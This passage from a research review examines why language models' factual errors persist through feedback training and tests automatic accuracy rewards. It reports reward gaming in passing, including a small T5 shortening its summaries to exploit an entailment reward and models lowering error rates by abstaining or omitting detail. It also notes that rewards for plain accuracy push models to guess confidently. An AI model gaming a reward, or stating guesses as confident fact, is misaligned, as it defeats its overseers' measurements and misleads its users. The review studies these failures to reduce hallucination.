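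Those results suggest that reasoning made o3 and o4-mini worse at keeping to a document, but models that reason can still do well at this. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 also reason before they answer, and they were among the best on the document test, with GPT-5 scoring almost twice as high as o3. We can't tell from the scores why o3 and o4-mini did worse, because the models differ in too many other respects, and GPT-4.1 is not known to share a base model with o3.

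GPT-5 also gave fewer false answers from memory than o3, although it gave slightly fewer correct ones. It abstained on 13.3 per cent of the questions, while o3 abstained on 1.9 per cent. Cheng and colleagues use the two models to illustrate a trade-off in which guessing is the best strategy for a model scored on plain accuracy, while a score based only on attempted answers favours caution. A developer that rewards correct answers and gives nothing for abstention would push a model towards o3's behaviour, whether a person or a program checks the answers.

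### How little of this reflects human raters

GPT-4's reward did not come only from human raters. On some prompts, OpenAI added a second reward during the comparison stage, produced by GPT-4 classifiers that followed human-written rules, mostly about when to refuse a request. Where the classifiers and the reward model conflicted, OpenAI rewrote some of the raters' choices in the reward model's training data and adjusted the weights to overcome unwanted preferences.

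Later training relied even less on human raters. Tülu, the public training recipe that AbstentionBench examined, takes most of its comparisons from a language model and ends with training on automatically checked rewards. DeepSeek-R1 learned largely from rewards for correct answers. If a model trained on such a mixture rarely misstates documents, the reason could be the human raters, an automatic judge, a program that checks answers or the base model.

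The FACTS scores also come only from finished models, so they don't show how much training reduced either kind of error. A developer could measure this by running both tests on copies of the model saved before and after the comparison stage, and by repeating that stage with human comparisons alone.

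## Replacing the rater with an automatic checker

If errors survive feedback training because raters miss them, a reward that catches them should remove them. Researchers have tested this by replacing the rater with a program. The verification-failure account predicts that the program should improve only a little on human comparisons for summaries of short documents, which raters can already check, and much more for claims about the world.

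### Summaries and entailment

A text entails a statement if a reader would conclude from the text that the statement is true. The news item about the Golden Gate Bridge entails "The bridge closed on Sunday". It doesn't entail "The bridge leads to Marin County", although that is also true. So if a source does not entail its summary, the summary contains a closed-domain error.

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, turned this test into a reward. They started with T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, which had learned to summarize BBC articles by imitation. In the reinforcement learning stage, a classifier read the article and each finished summary and estimated the probability of entailment. The summarizer's reward was

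> (1 − α) × log P(article entails summary) − α × log(π / π₀)

Here π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the supervised model give to the summary. The second term keeps the summarizer close to the supervised model, as the KL penalty does in ordinary feedback training. The training used no human comparisons of summaries.

Afterwards, three people judged each summary of 100 test articles and rejected it if it departed even slightly from the article. The table compares their verdicts with the classifier's on the full test set.

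| Source of the summaries | Supported, according to people | Supported, according to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BBC journalists | 23.6% | not reported |
| Supervised model | 27.3% | 63.9% |
| Supervised model, filtered examples | 31.3% | 74.5% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 39.0% | 83.2% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 56.6% | 94.7% |

When people judged the summaries, the odds of an error were 0.29 times as high for the best trained model as for the supervised model. The stretches of text its summaries shared with the article remained about one word long on average, so it did not achieve this by copying. People also found its summaries better at picking out the main point.

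This large gain is little evidence about the effect of raters, because raters had no part in training the supervised model. That model was trained on the BBC's introductory sentences, most of which contain information that isn't in the article body. It learned to add such information, and the reward partly corrected this. Using the classifier only to remove unsupported examples from the supervised training data helped much less, and the difference from the ordinary supervised model could be due to chance.

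Roit and colleagues ran a more relevant test on the Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues had used to train their summarizer with human comparisons. They trained T5 on these posts with the entailment reward and compared its summaries with the published ones from the earlier model. They scored the summaries automatically with the classifier and with Q², which checks a summary using questions about it.

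| Summaries of Reddit posts | Entailed, according to the classifier | Q² score | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, supervised | 94.1% | 74.3 | 27.7 |
| T5, entailment reward | 99.4% | 77.6 | 26.6 |
| Earlier model, human comparisons | 94.6% | 74.2 | 37.1 |

The classifier rejected 5.4 per cent of the summaries from the model trained on human comparisons and 0.6 per cent of those from the model trained on entailment. The human-trained summaries were longer, so they had more chances to contain an error. But if every word carried the same risk, shortening them to 26.6 words would lower their rejection rate only to about 4 per cent, so length explains less than a third of the gap.

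This suggests that even well-trained raters with a short post to check against left some errors in place. However, people never rated the faithfulness of both sets of summaries, and the classifier's scores are naturally biased towards a model trained on them. On Q², which was not used in training, the gap was about 3 points. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, it was less than 1 point. These small gains fit the account's prediction for short documents, but the two summarizers also started from different models.

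### Biographies checked against Wikipedia

For claims about the world, the checker needs a source of facts. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used Wikipedia. A model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into atomic facts, and a smaller model checked whether the person's Wikipedia article supported each one. The biography's score was the share of its facts that were supported, as in FActScore.

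The researchers then took every pair of the ten biographies for each person and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. This produced up to 45 comparisons per person, or about 13,000 in total, which they used for DPO. Professional fact-checkers in an earlier study needed about nine minutes per biography, so checking all 2,960 by hand would have taken more than 440 hours.

The team repeated the procedure with questions about medical conditions. The table shows the average number of true and false facts per answer for versions of Llama 2 7B, on people and conditions left out of training.

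| Training | Biographies, true | Biographies, false | Medical, true | Medical, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Supervised stage, then Wikipedia check | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama 2-Chat (human comparisons) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Llama 2-Chat, then Wikipedia check | 19.9 | 4.1 | 9.4 | 5.3 |

The specialized model made fewer than a third as many false claims in biographies as Llama 2-Chat. This does not fairly compare checkers with raters, because Meta trained Llama 2-Chat for general conversation, while the specialized model was trained on the task being tested. Comparing Llama 2-Chat before and after further training on the Wikipedia checks is more informative. That training reduced false facts in biographies by more than a third, so it removed errors that training on human comparisons had left, but it reduced false facts in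 medical answers by only 5 per cent.

People confirmed the improvement for an older model, Llama 1 7B. Given the title of the right Wikipedia article, they judged 58 per cent of the facts in the supervised model's biographies correct, and 85 per cent after training on the checks. For medical answers, the figure rose from 66 to 84 per cent. The odds ratios for errors are 0.25 and 0.38, close to the 0.29 for BBC summaries. The similar ratios don't show that raters would have missed both kinds of error equally often, because people counted individual facts in one study and whole summaries in the other, and neither supervised model had been through a comparison stage.

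#### A reward without any facts

Tian and colleagues also built a checker that did not look anything up. It turned each claim into a question, so that "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" became "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama 1 7B answered the question 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group with the same meaning. A claim scored highly if the model kept giving the same answer, whether or not that answer was true.

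Training Llama 2 7B on these scores reduced false facts per biography from 5.2 to 2.1, almost as much as the Wikipedia check did. True facts also fell slightly, from 12.2 to 11.3, whereas the Wikipedia check increased them. The improvement is hard to explain under the verification-failure account, because a reward can evidently remove many false claims without access to the truth, by discouraging claims that a language model makes inconsistently.

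### Accuracy as one goal among several

A developer of a general assistant can't reward accuracy alone. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied how learning to follow instructions of all kinds affects a model's factual accuracy. They first fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 70B on 3,200 answers written by people. The fine-tuned model then scored its own answers by how well they followed instructions, and the researchers used these scores, with no human ratings, to choose the preferred answers for DPO.

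To improve accuracy, they changed both stages. For questions that call for facts, the model imitated answers from its own base version instead of answers written by people. In the comparison stage, they added pairs of answers ranked by a checker that looked up each claim. The table shows facts per biography for different combinations of these changes.

| Demonstrations | Comparisons | True | False |
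|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model with five examples) | None | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Human | None | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Human | Instruction following | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Human | Instruction following and accuracy | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Partly the model's own | Instruction following | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| Partly the model's own | Instruction following and accuracy | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Ordinary training made the model produce many more false facts. In the comparison stage, most of the increase came from longer answers. The total number of facts rose from 47.9 to 59.6, which at the supervised model's error rate would account for 6.5 of the 8.2 additional false facts.

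Adding the accuracy checks to the comparisons reduced false facts from 35.0 to 30.3. Changing only the demonstrations reduced them to 28.7, and doing both gave almost the same result, 28.5. The checking reward therefore worked, but in this experiment imitating the original demonstrations had caused at least as much of the problem. In a separate test, the model with both changes followed instructions about as well as the ordinary one.

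Lin and colleagues also found that training a model on correct preferences can make it less accurate. In a pilot study with the 7-billion-parameter version, they paired biographies the model wrote without documents with better ones it wrote using retrieved documents, and always marked the latter as preferred. After DPO on these pairs, the model made 34.9 false claims per biography when writing without documents, up from 23.7. A model trained instead on pairs of biographies that were all written without documents and ranked by a checker made 20.7. The researchers think the document-based biographies trained the model to write about things it hadn't learned.

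### Three ways to make fewer errors

If a model's output gives 1927 as the year the Golden Gate Bridge opened, correcting the date, leaving it out, or replacing it with "I don't know" would each remove the error. Only the correction gives the user a true date, but a study that reports only an error rate doesn't distinguish between the three.

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes RLFH, a method in which a model splits its own answers into statements, compares each with retrieved documents and rates how informative it is. RLFH assigns the reward for each statement at the point in the answer where that statement ends, so the model gets credit for a true statement even if the next one is false. The researchers trained the model on general factual questions and tested it on biographies, among other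 tasks.

| Biographies | True facts | False facts | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 20.9 | 23.1 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, judging itself | 17.5 | 15.5 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 17.6 | 12.5 | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judging itself | 17.3 | 11.0 | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judged by DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.7 | 2.6 | 97% |

Qwen made fewer claims and declined more requests. Llama changed only a little when it judged itself. When another model judged it, Llama answered nearly every request but wrote much less, so it made far fewer false claims but also two-thirds fewer true ones. On the general questions, when Llama judged itself, its true facts per answer rose from 4.6 to 6.2 and its false ones fell from 2.4 to 2.1.

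Tian and colleagues' specialized model also improved in the first way, stating more true facts and fewer false ones. Roit and colleagues' summarizer often dropped details instead. Of 60 cases where the classifier's verdict on a summary changed during training, 27 involved leaving something out and 13 involved replacing a specific statement with a broader one, such as saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" rather than "landed in Florida". The smallest version of T5 exploited the reward by cutting its summaries to half the usual length.

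#### Abstention and the value of a guess

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) reported in *KnowRL* that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 78.0 to 57.7 per cent over training, while the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 20.3 to 40.7 per cent. The model answered about five of the 300 test questions correctly both before and after training, so the improvement came entirely from declining to answer more often.

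The reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. It also gives up to 1 point for the share of statements in the model's reasoning that an external source supports, and 1 point for the right format. The fact-checking reward contributed little. Without it, the model was wrong on 60.7 per cent of questions, 3 percentage points more than with the full reward. When the answer reward was removed instead, the model was wrong on 80.7 per cent.

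When Ren and colleagues changed the reward for declining from 1 to −1 and kept everything else the same, wrong answers returned to 78.7 per cent. A right answer earns 2 and a wrong one −1, so a model with probability p of being right earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average by guessing. This is better than a reward of 1 for declining only if p is above two-thirds, but better than a reward of −1 whenever p is above zero. The table applies the same calculation to other rewards, leaving out any points for format or reasoning.

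| Reward for correct, declined and wrong answers | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0% |
| 1, 0, −1 | 50% |
| 2, 1, −1 | 67% |
| 2, −1, −1 | 0% |

*TruthRL* (2025) uses the second of these rewards. In Ren and colleagues' tests, it reduced the same model's wrong answers to 61.0 per cent. The model again abstained more often but did not answer more questions correctly.

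*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to questions with supplied documents. Some questions came with documents that lacked the necessary evidence, and the right response to those was to decline. The paper argues that a model trained only to minimize hallucination will refuse questions it could answer. Its reward for a correct answer equals the starting model's hallucination rate, and its penalty for a false answer equals the starting model's rate of correct answers. A model that starts with 60 per cent of its responses correct and 20 per cent hallucinated should therefore guess only if its chance of being right is above 75 per cent. If the starting rates are reversed, the threshold is 25 per cent.

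FaithRL also gives less credit to reasoning steps that the documents don't support. Compared with earlier reinforcement learning methods, it lowered hallucination by 4.7 percentage points on average and raised the share of correct responses by 1.6 points. Correct responses include proper refusals of unanswerable questions, so some or all of both changes could come from the model refusing more often.

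#### Rewards for detail

Long answers need a different safeguard, because a model can score well on accuracy by saying very little. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding accuracy alone led to much shorter answers. Rewarding the number of true facts as well let models score well by adding irrelevant ones. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one model said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

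The researchers therefore added a third part to the reward:

> F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × J

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. Suppose one answer makes ten claims, all true, and another makes 40, of which 34 are true. The first part is higher for the short answer (0.91 versus 0.83). With λ = 0.1, the sum of the first two parts is slightly higher for the long answer (1.18 versus 1.15).

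On six tests of long answers, training with this reward cut the share of false or unsupported claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points and increased the number of supported facts by 23 per cent. The checker used Google Search and took less than five seconds per answer. This is the strongest recent result for errors about the world, because neither shorter answers nor abstention can explain the rise in supported facts.

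Other researchers have built coverage into the reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks how many of the relevant facts known to the base model appear in an answer, and *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) scores answers against a list of the information each question calls for.

### Errors that the checker misses

Training against a checker tends to leave the errors that the checker can't detect. Roit and colleagues' classifier accepted 94.7 per cent of the best model's summaries, but people accepted 56.6 per cent. The odds ratio for errors was 0.10 by the classifier's judgments and 0.29 by people's, so the improvement looked much larger when measured with the classifier.

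A majority of the human judges rejected 39 of that model's 100 summaries. In 28 of these, the fault was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or job title that wasn't in the article. One summary correctly called Kevin O'Malley an ambassador, but the article didn't mention that he was one. The classifier had accepted most of these additions. Roit and colleagues suggest that it relied on facts from its training instead of the article. A checker with this fault would accept a mention of Marin County in a summary of the bridge item.

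Using several checkers can filter out mistakes that only one of them makes, but not those they all share. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) keeps a pair of summaries for training only if all the chosen checkers agree on which is better. The risk of undetected mistakes is greatest when a model judges itself, as in RLFH. Wen, Lou and colleagues warn that such a model could produce false statements and then confirm them.

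Similar checkers also produce many of the final scores. Chen and colleagues evaluated their model with the original, slower version of the program they had adapted for training. This guards against quirks of the faster version, but a false claim that both versions accept would still count as true. Tian and colleagues' human check is therefore valuable. For biographies, people found 85 per cent of facts correct, compared with an automatic score of 92 per cent, so the automatic score overstated the final accuracy but not the size of the gain.

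### Why a working checker doesn't identify the cause

These experiments show that a reward for accuracy can reduce both kinds of error, but they don't show that errors persisted under human feedback because raters missed them. If raters had spotted every false claim in a biography but still chosen the longer, livelier version, replacing them with a program that counts only true and false facts would have reduced errors just as well.

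Besides changing the detection rate, the program scores answers without regard to style, applies the same standard to each one, and can supply thousands of comparisons on a single task. It may also treat abstention differently. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, changing the reward for declining to answer moved the error rate by 21 points, even though the evaluator's ability to recognize a wrong answer stayed the same. Raters in Hosking and colleagues' study marked answers down heavily for refusing, so a program that penalizes refusal less could outperform them without detecting errors any better.

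A more direct test of the cause would be to train two models on choices from the same raters, giving the raters search tools for one model and not for the other.

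## Other explanations of the same pattern

An assistant may make fewer errors about documents than about the world for reasons unrelated to what raters can check. Reading may be easier for the model than recall, or demonstrations may have trained it to respond even when it had no basis for an answer. Developers may reward guessing more than abstention, and raters may notice errors but forgive them. These causes would act at different stages of training, so measuring the model before and after each stage could distinguish them, even where they would produce the same finished model.

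### Reading and recall

The answer to a question about a document is usually in the document. A model asked how long the Golden Gate Bridge closed has to find "six hours" in the news item and repeat it. The opening date of a little-known bridge, however, may never have appeared in the model's training text. If this difference explains the pattern, the base model should make more errors about the world than about documents before anyone has rated its answers.

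Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason to expect errors of recall. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from anything else it has learned. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once to estimate how often something new would turn up. For a base model, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99 per cent probability,

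> error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration and is usually small in base models. With 100 million examples and s at 20 per cent, the model's error rate must be at least 18 per cent minus δ. This bound holds even if the training text contains no errors.

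A supplied document avoids this limit, because the model doesn't need to have seen the fact before. But the model can still misread the document. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. They attribute such errors to the model being poorly suited to the task, partly because it receives words in chunks such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts reliably.

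A clean test would be to give a base model the same questions with and without a page that contains the answer. OpenAI's figures for GPT-3 can't replace this test, because the model's closed-domain errors came from customers' writing tasks and its open-domain errors came from questions about myths.

Closed-domain errors could fall further than open-domain errors during the comparison stage even if raters caught both kinds equally well. That stage can't supply a fact that the starting model lacks, so it can reduce open-domain errors caused by missing facts only by teaching the model to abstain. In a closed-domain task, the document usually gives the model the information it needs to answer correctly. This explanation remains an alternative to the verification-failure account even if that account is meant to explain only the change during training, not the gap at the start.

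A test could separate the two causes by using only questions that the starting model sometimes answers correctly, for example at least once in ten attempts. If errors about the world still fell less than closed-domain errors, missing knowledge would be an unlikely reason.

### Imitating people who know more

In *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a 2021 post on the AI Alignment Forum, Leo Gao argued that imitation itself teaches a model to make things up. Behavior cloning is the technical name for training a model on demonstrations, as in the supervised stage. The person who writes a demonstration often knows things that the model doesn't and that the prompt doesn't contain. The model's best imitation is to guess the missing information and then write as confidently as someone who had it. In symbols,

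> P(answer) = Σ P(answer | h) × P(h)

where h is what the writer might have known, and the sum runs over all the possibilities. Suppose people write answers to 1,000 questions about when bridges opened, and they always give a date. When the model meets a bridge it has no information about, the closest imitation is still a date. Gao was especially worried that this failure is silent, because nothing in the answer shows that the model guessed.

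John Schulman made a similar argument in his April 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, one of his examples was a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the answer, *Solo*, isn't in the base model's training text, a correct demonstration trains the model to answer even when it lacks the information. Demonstration writers can't easily avoid this because they usually don't know which facts the model has learned. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model learns from a larger one's answers, as Alpaca did.

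This explanation predicts that errors about the world increase during the supervised stage, while errors about documents increase much less because the writer and the model work from the same text. Gao noted that giving the model all of the writer's information would fix the problem in theory but is impractical in most situations. A closed-domain task comes close to this, unless the writer adds general knowledge, as BBC journalists often did. Imitation could therefore produce the same difference between the two kinds of error before raters compare any answers.

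Both men thought reinforcement learning could help, because a consistently overconfident model will earn less reward, at least if the reward is accurate. Schulman thought demonstrations could teach a model how to express doubt, but that it would need reinforcement learning to learn when to express it.

#### Training on unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the argument on Google's PaLM 2-S base model in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used short factual questions, such as where a place is, with no documents. They collected 170 answers from the model to each question, using ten prompts with different worked examples, and classed a fact as unknown to the model if every answer was wrong. They then trained copies of the model on equally large sets of questions and correct answers, varying the share of unknown facts, and tested the copies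 on other questions.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped after five to ten passes through the data, at the point of best performance, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned all the examples, and its accuracy had fallen. A regression across the runs gave

> accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × known − 8.3 × unknown

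where "known" and "unknown" are the shares of the whole training set that the model had learned of each type. If half the examples are unknown, learning them all costs about 4 percentage points compared with learning only the known half.

Training also made the model worse at recalling facts it had learned earlier. When it trained only on facts that were new to it, its accuracy on the facts it had previously answered most reliably fell from 95.6 per cent at the early stopping point to 55.8 per cent after 50 passes. Accuracy fell even on types of question absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues think this is because the model learned a general habit of giving answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support.

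They then replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". The table shows results, as shares of all test questions, for a training set in which half the facts were unknown. The last two rows combine the published accuracy on answered questions with the share answered.

| Label for unknown facts | Length of training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
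| Correct answer | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Changing the labels removed more than 60 per cent of the wrong answers but also lowered the share of right answers by 4 to 7 points. No rater judged the model's answers, so demonstrations alone can strongly affect how often a model guesses.

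The experiment used a single model, and most of the harm appeared only after unusually long training. Its results are also compatible with the verification-failure account, since imitation may produce many of the false claims, which then persist through the comparison stage because raters don't notice them. But some of the harm occurs before that stage. In the FLAME experiments by Lin and colleagues, false facts per biography had already doubled after training on human demonstrations.

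#### Unfamiliar questions

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that when a model can't answer, it gives a "blind guess", the response that would have worked best on average for the unfamiliar examples in its training data.

In one experiment, two copies of Llama 2 7B were trained on multiple-choice questions with four options. In the first copy's training data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second copy's data, they were split evenly between B and C. Both copies tended to pick the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's choices approached an even spread over all four options, and the second copy's approached half B and half C.

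They found a similar effect with trivia questions. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions did so more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they used the same number of "I don't know" labels without matching them to unfamiliar questions, the model abstained at a similar rate however familiar the question was. Demonstrations of abstention therefore help only if they match gaps in the model's knowledge, which the people writing the demonstrations usually can't see, as Schulman pointed out.

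Reward models also guess when judging unfamiliar answers. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. If all the unfamiliar examples in training were correct answers, the reward model tended to approve unfamiliar answers, including false ones. If they were all wrong answers, it tended to reject unfamiliar answers.

Even if raters catch every false claim they see, errors about the world may survive because the reward model also has to score claims about people and places that no rater has judged. It can compare a summary with the document in the prompt, but it has no such document for an obscure biography. This could fit the verification-failure account as another failure to check, but it would need a different remedy, because giving raters a search engine would help only partly if the reward model still had to score new claims without looking them up.

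#### Interference between similar facts

Gekhman and colleagues' model may have lost facts for another reason. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the loss in three newer models, then tested whether it came from imitation or from new facts interfering with similar old ones.

A model was trained on invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets completely. With a million new facts, realistic names reduced its accuracy on real places it had previously known by 39 percentage points. Codes never reduced it by more than 4 points. With 10,000 facts, the losses were 10.3 points for realistic names, 2.1 for codes, and somewhere in between for names that were partly code.

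If the cause were a general habit of answering without knowing, both sets should have done similar damage, because both taught the model to answer questions about unknown places. Kaplan and colleagues therefore favour interference, where, for example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes the model more likely to place Milan there too. But a model could also learn to guess only about places with strange codes for names, and this habit would hardly affect questions about Milan. The experiment also counts wrong answers only on questions the model had previously answered correctly, so it doesn't measure guessing about facts the model never had.

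A penalty for changing the model's output probabilities cut the loss in the main experiment from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. The KL penalty in the comparison stage works similarly, so this damage may be greater in the supervised stage, which normally has no such penalty.

### No credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because of how developers grade models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

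Suppose a test includes this question and gives 1 point for the right date and nothing for any other response. A model with no information has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing correctly, so a guess earns about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing gives a higher average score however small the chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If the model's chance of being right is p, an answer is worth on average

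> p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). Guessing the birthday now scores −2.99 points on average, while an answer that is 80 per cent likely to be right scores 0.2.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its scoring guide may rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

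This explanation predicts that the model will guess wherever it lacks an answer. This happens mostly when it answers from memory, but also when it is given a document that doesn't contain the requested fact. Giving the model a search engine won't remove the incentive, because guessing is still rewarded when the search finds nothing.

The weak point in Kalai and colleagues' explanation is the link from benchmarks to training. Developers presumably prefer training methods that raise benchmark scores, but Kalai and colleagues argue for this link without measuring it. Kang and colleagues provide more direct evidence from reinforcement learning experiments in which the score was itself the training reward. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. Abstaining scored −3 in one version and 0 in the other.

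On a four-option question, a blind guess is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. Guessing is therefore better than abstaining in the first version, where abstaining loses 3 points, but worse in the second, where it loses none. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed in the first version and abstained in the second. The difference came from the reward for abstaining, not the ability to recognize wrong answers, as in Ren and colleagues' experiment.

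Human raters don't have to follow such a rule. They can prefer "I don't know" to a date they know is wrong, but they will probably prefer the date if they can't tell. If so, abstention loses because raters can't check the answers, and the grading explanation becomes part of the verification-failure account. Hosking and colleagues found that refusals sharply lower quality scores, but this doesn't show how raters choose between a refusal and an answer they know to be false. Researchers could test this with a simple experiment in which they mark the false answers as false and ask raters to choose between them and "I don't know".

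### Errors that raters notice and accept

Raters may notice an error in an answer and still choose it because it is more useful or detailed. OpenAI's instruction to put helpfulness first gave InstructGPT's raters a reason to do this. If they did, both closed-domain and open-domain errors could increase in the comparison stage, which would fit InstructGPT's closed-domain results better than the verification-failure account does.

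Lin and colleagues argue that standard rewards often favour longer, more detailed responses, which leads models to make more false claims. Because the preferences in their experiments came from a model, the results show that a preference for detail can increase errors, but they don't show that people recognize the errors and accept them.

Error rates after training can't show which of these happened. In the earlier toy model, a rater who noticed an invention always chose the clean answer. Suppose instead that the rater does so only with probability c. The clean answer then wins with probability

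> p = dc + (1 − d)q

If raters who miss an invention still pick the clean answer 45 per cent of the time (q = 0.45), a rater who notices 10 per cent of inventions and always rejects them picks the clean answer 50.5 per cent of the time overall. A rater who notices 90 per cent of inventions but rejects only 51 per cent of those picks the clean answer 50.4 per cent of the time. Models trained on their choices would be almost identical, although the first rater needs better tools and the second needs different instructions.

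Longer answers also take longer to check, so raters who choose them may have missed the errors rather than accepted them, as the verification-failure account holds. Asking raters to mark every error before they choose would separate the two explanations, although marking errors could make raters care more about them.

### Reliance on memory or on the document

The two kinds of error can also move in opposite directions because a model has to choose between what it learned in training and the text it is given. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this without feedback training, using methods that altered how Llama 2-Chat generated text but left its parameters unchanged. Contrastive decoding compares two sets of word probabilities, for example from a stronger and a weaker model or from different layers of one model, and favours words that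 are more probable in the more reliable set. Representation editing shifts the model's internal activity in a direction associated with true answers.

To test faithfulness, the researchers put false or outdated facts in the prompt and asked questions that depended on them. In one example, they wrote that Stan Lee created the television show *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the United States is German, then asked for the official language of the country where the spouse of the show's creator is a citizen. The faithful answer is German. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with ten worked examples in the faithfulness prompts.

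| Method | Type | TruthfulQA score, all true options | Faithful to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.6 | 81.3% |
| DoLa | Contrastive decoding | 60.8 | 66.5% |
| ICD | Contrastive decoding | 69.1 | 64.9% |
| ITI | Representation editing | 54.7 | 67.5% |
| TruthX | Representation editing | 73.9 | 32.7% |

Every method reduced faithfulness by at least 13 points. The gains in factuality were less consistent. ITI's gain was negligible, and both DoLa and ITI made the model slightly worse at picking the single best answer.

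The harm is probably smaller on ordinary documents than on this test, which was designed so that the text contradicted the model's memory. A model that fails to answer "German" when the text gives it as the official language of the United States may still summarize an accurate news item well. The methods could also have harmed multi-step reasoning in general.

Supervised training can also shift the balance between the two kinds of hallucination. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), Goyal and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model relies more on memory and less on supplied text if many of its training examples have answers it already knows. Gekhman and colleagues' results support training on known facts to protect recall, so this choice of data could reduce errors about the world but increase errors about supplied documents.

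*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that three instruction-tuning datasets contained few examples whose answers depend on supplied text. Marking those examples during training improved the models' performance on document tasks. A developer could therefore damage faithfulness by including too few such examples, even if raters made no mistakes.

InstructGPT made more errors about documents than the supervised model did, but it answered more questions about myths truthfully. Greater reliance on memory would produce this pattern, but so could several other differences between the two models.

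### Predictions by stage

The table applies when the questions are comparable and the documents contain the answer. The column for each of the two stages shows changes during that stage, and a dash means that the explanation makes no direct prediction.

| Explanation | Base model | Supervised stage, closed-domain | Supervised stage, open-domain | Comparison stage, closed-domain | Comparison stage, open-domain |
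|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters can't check facts | – | – | – | Errors fall | Errors fall less, or rise |
| Reading is easier than recall | More open-domain errors | – | – | Errors can fall a long way | Errors fall mainly through abstention |
| Imitation of people who know more | – | Little change if demonstrations keep to the document | Errors rise on unfamiliar facts | – | Errors fall if the reward favours justified abstention |
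| No credit for "I don't know" | – | – | – | Little change | Guessing persists or rises |
| Raters accept errors for the sake of detail | – | – | – | Errors persist or rise | Errors persist or rise |

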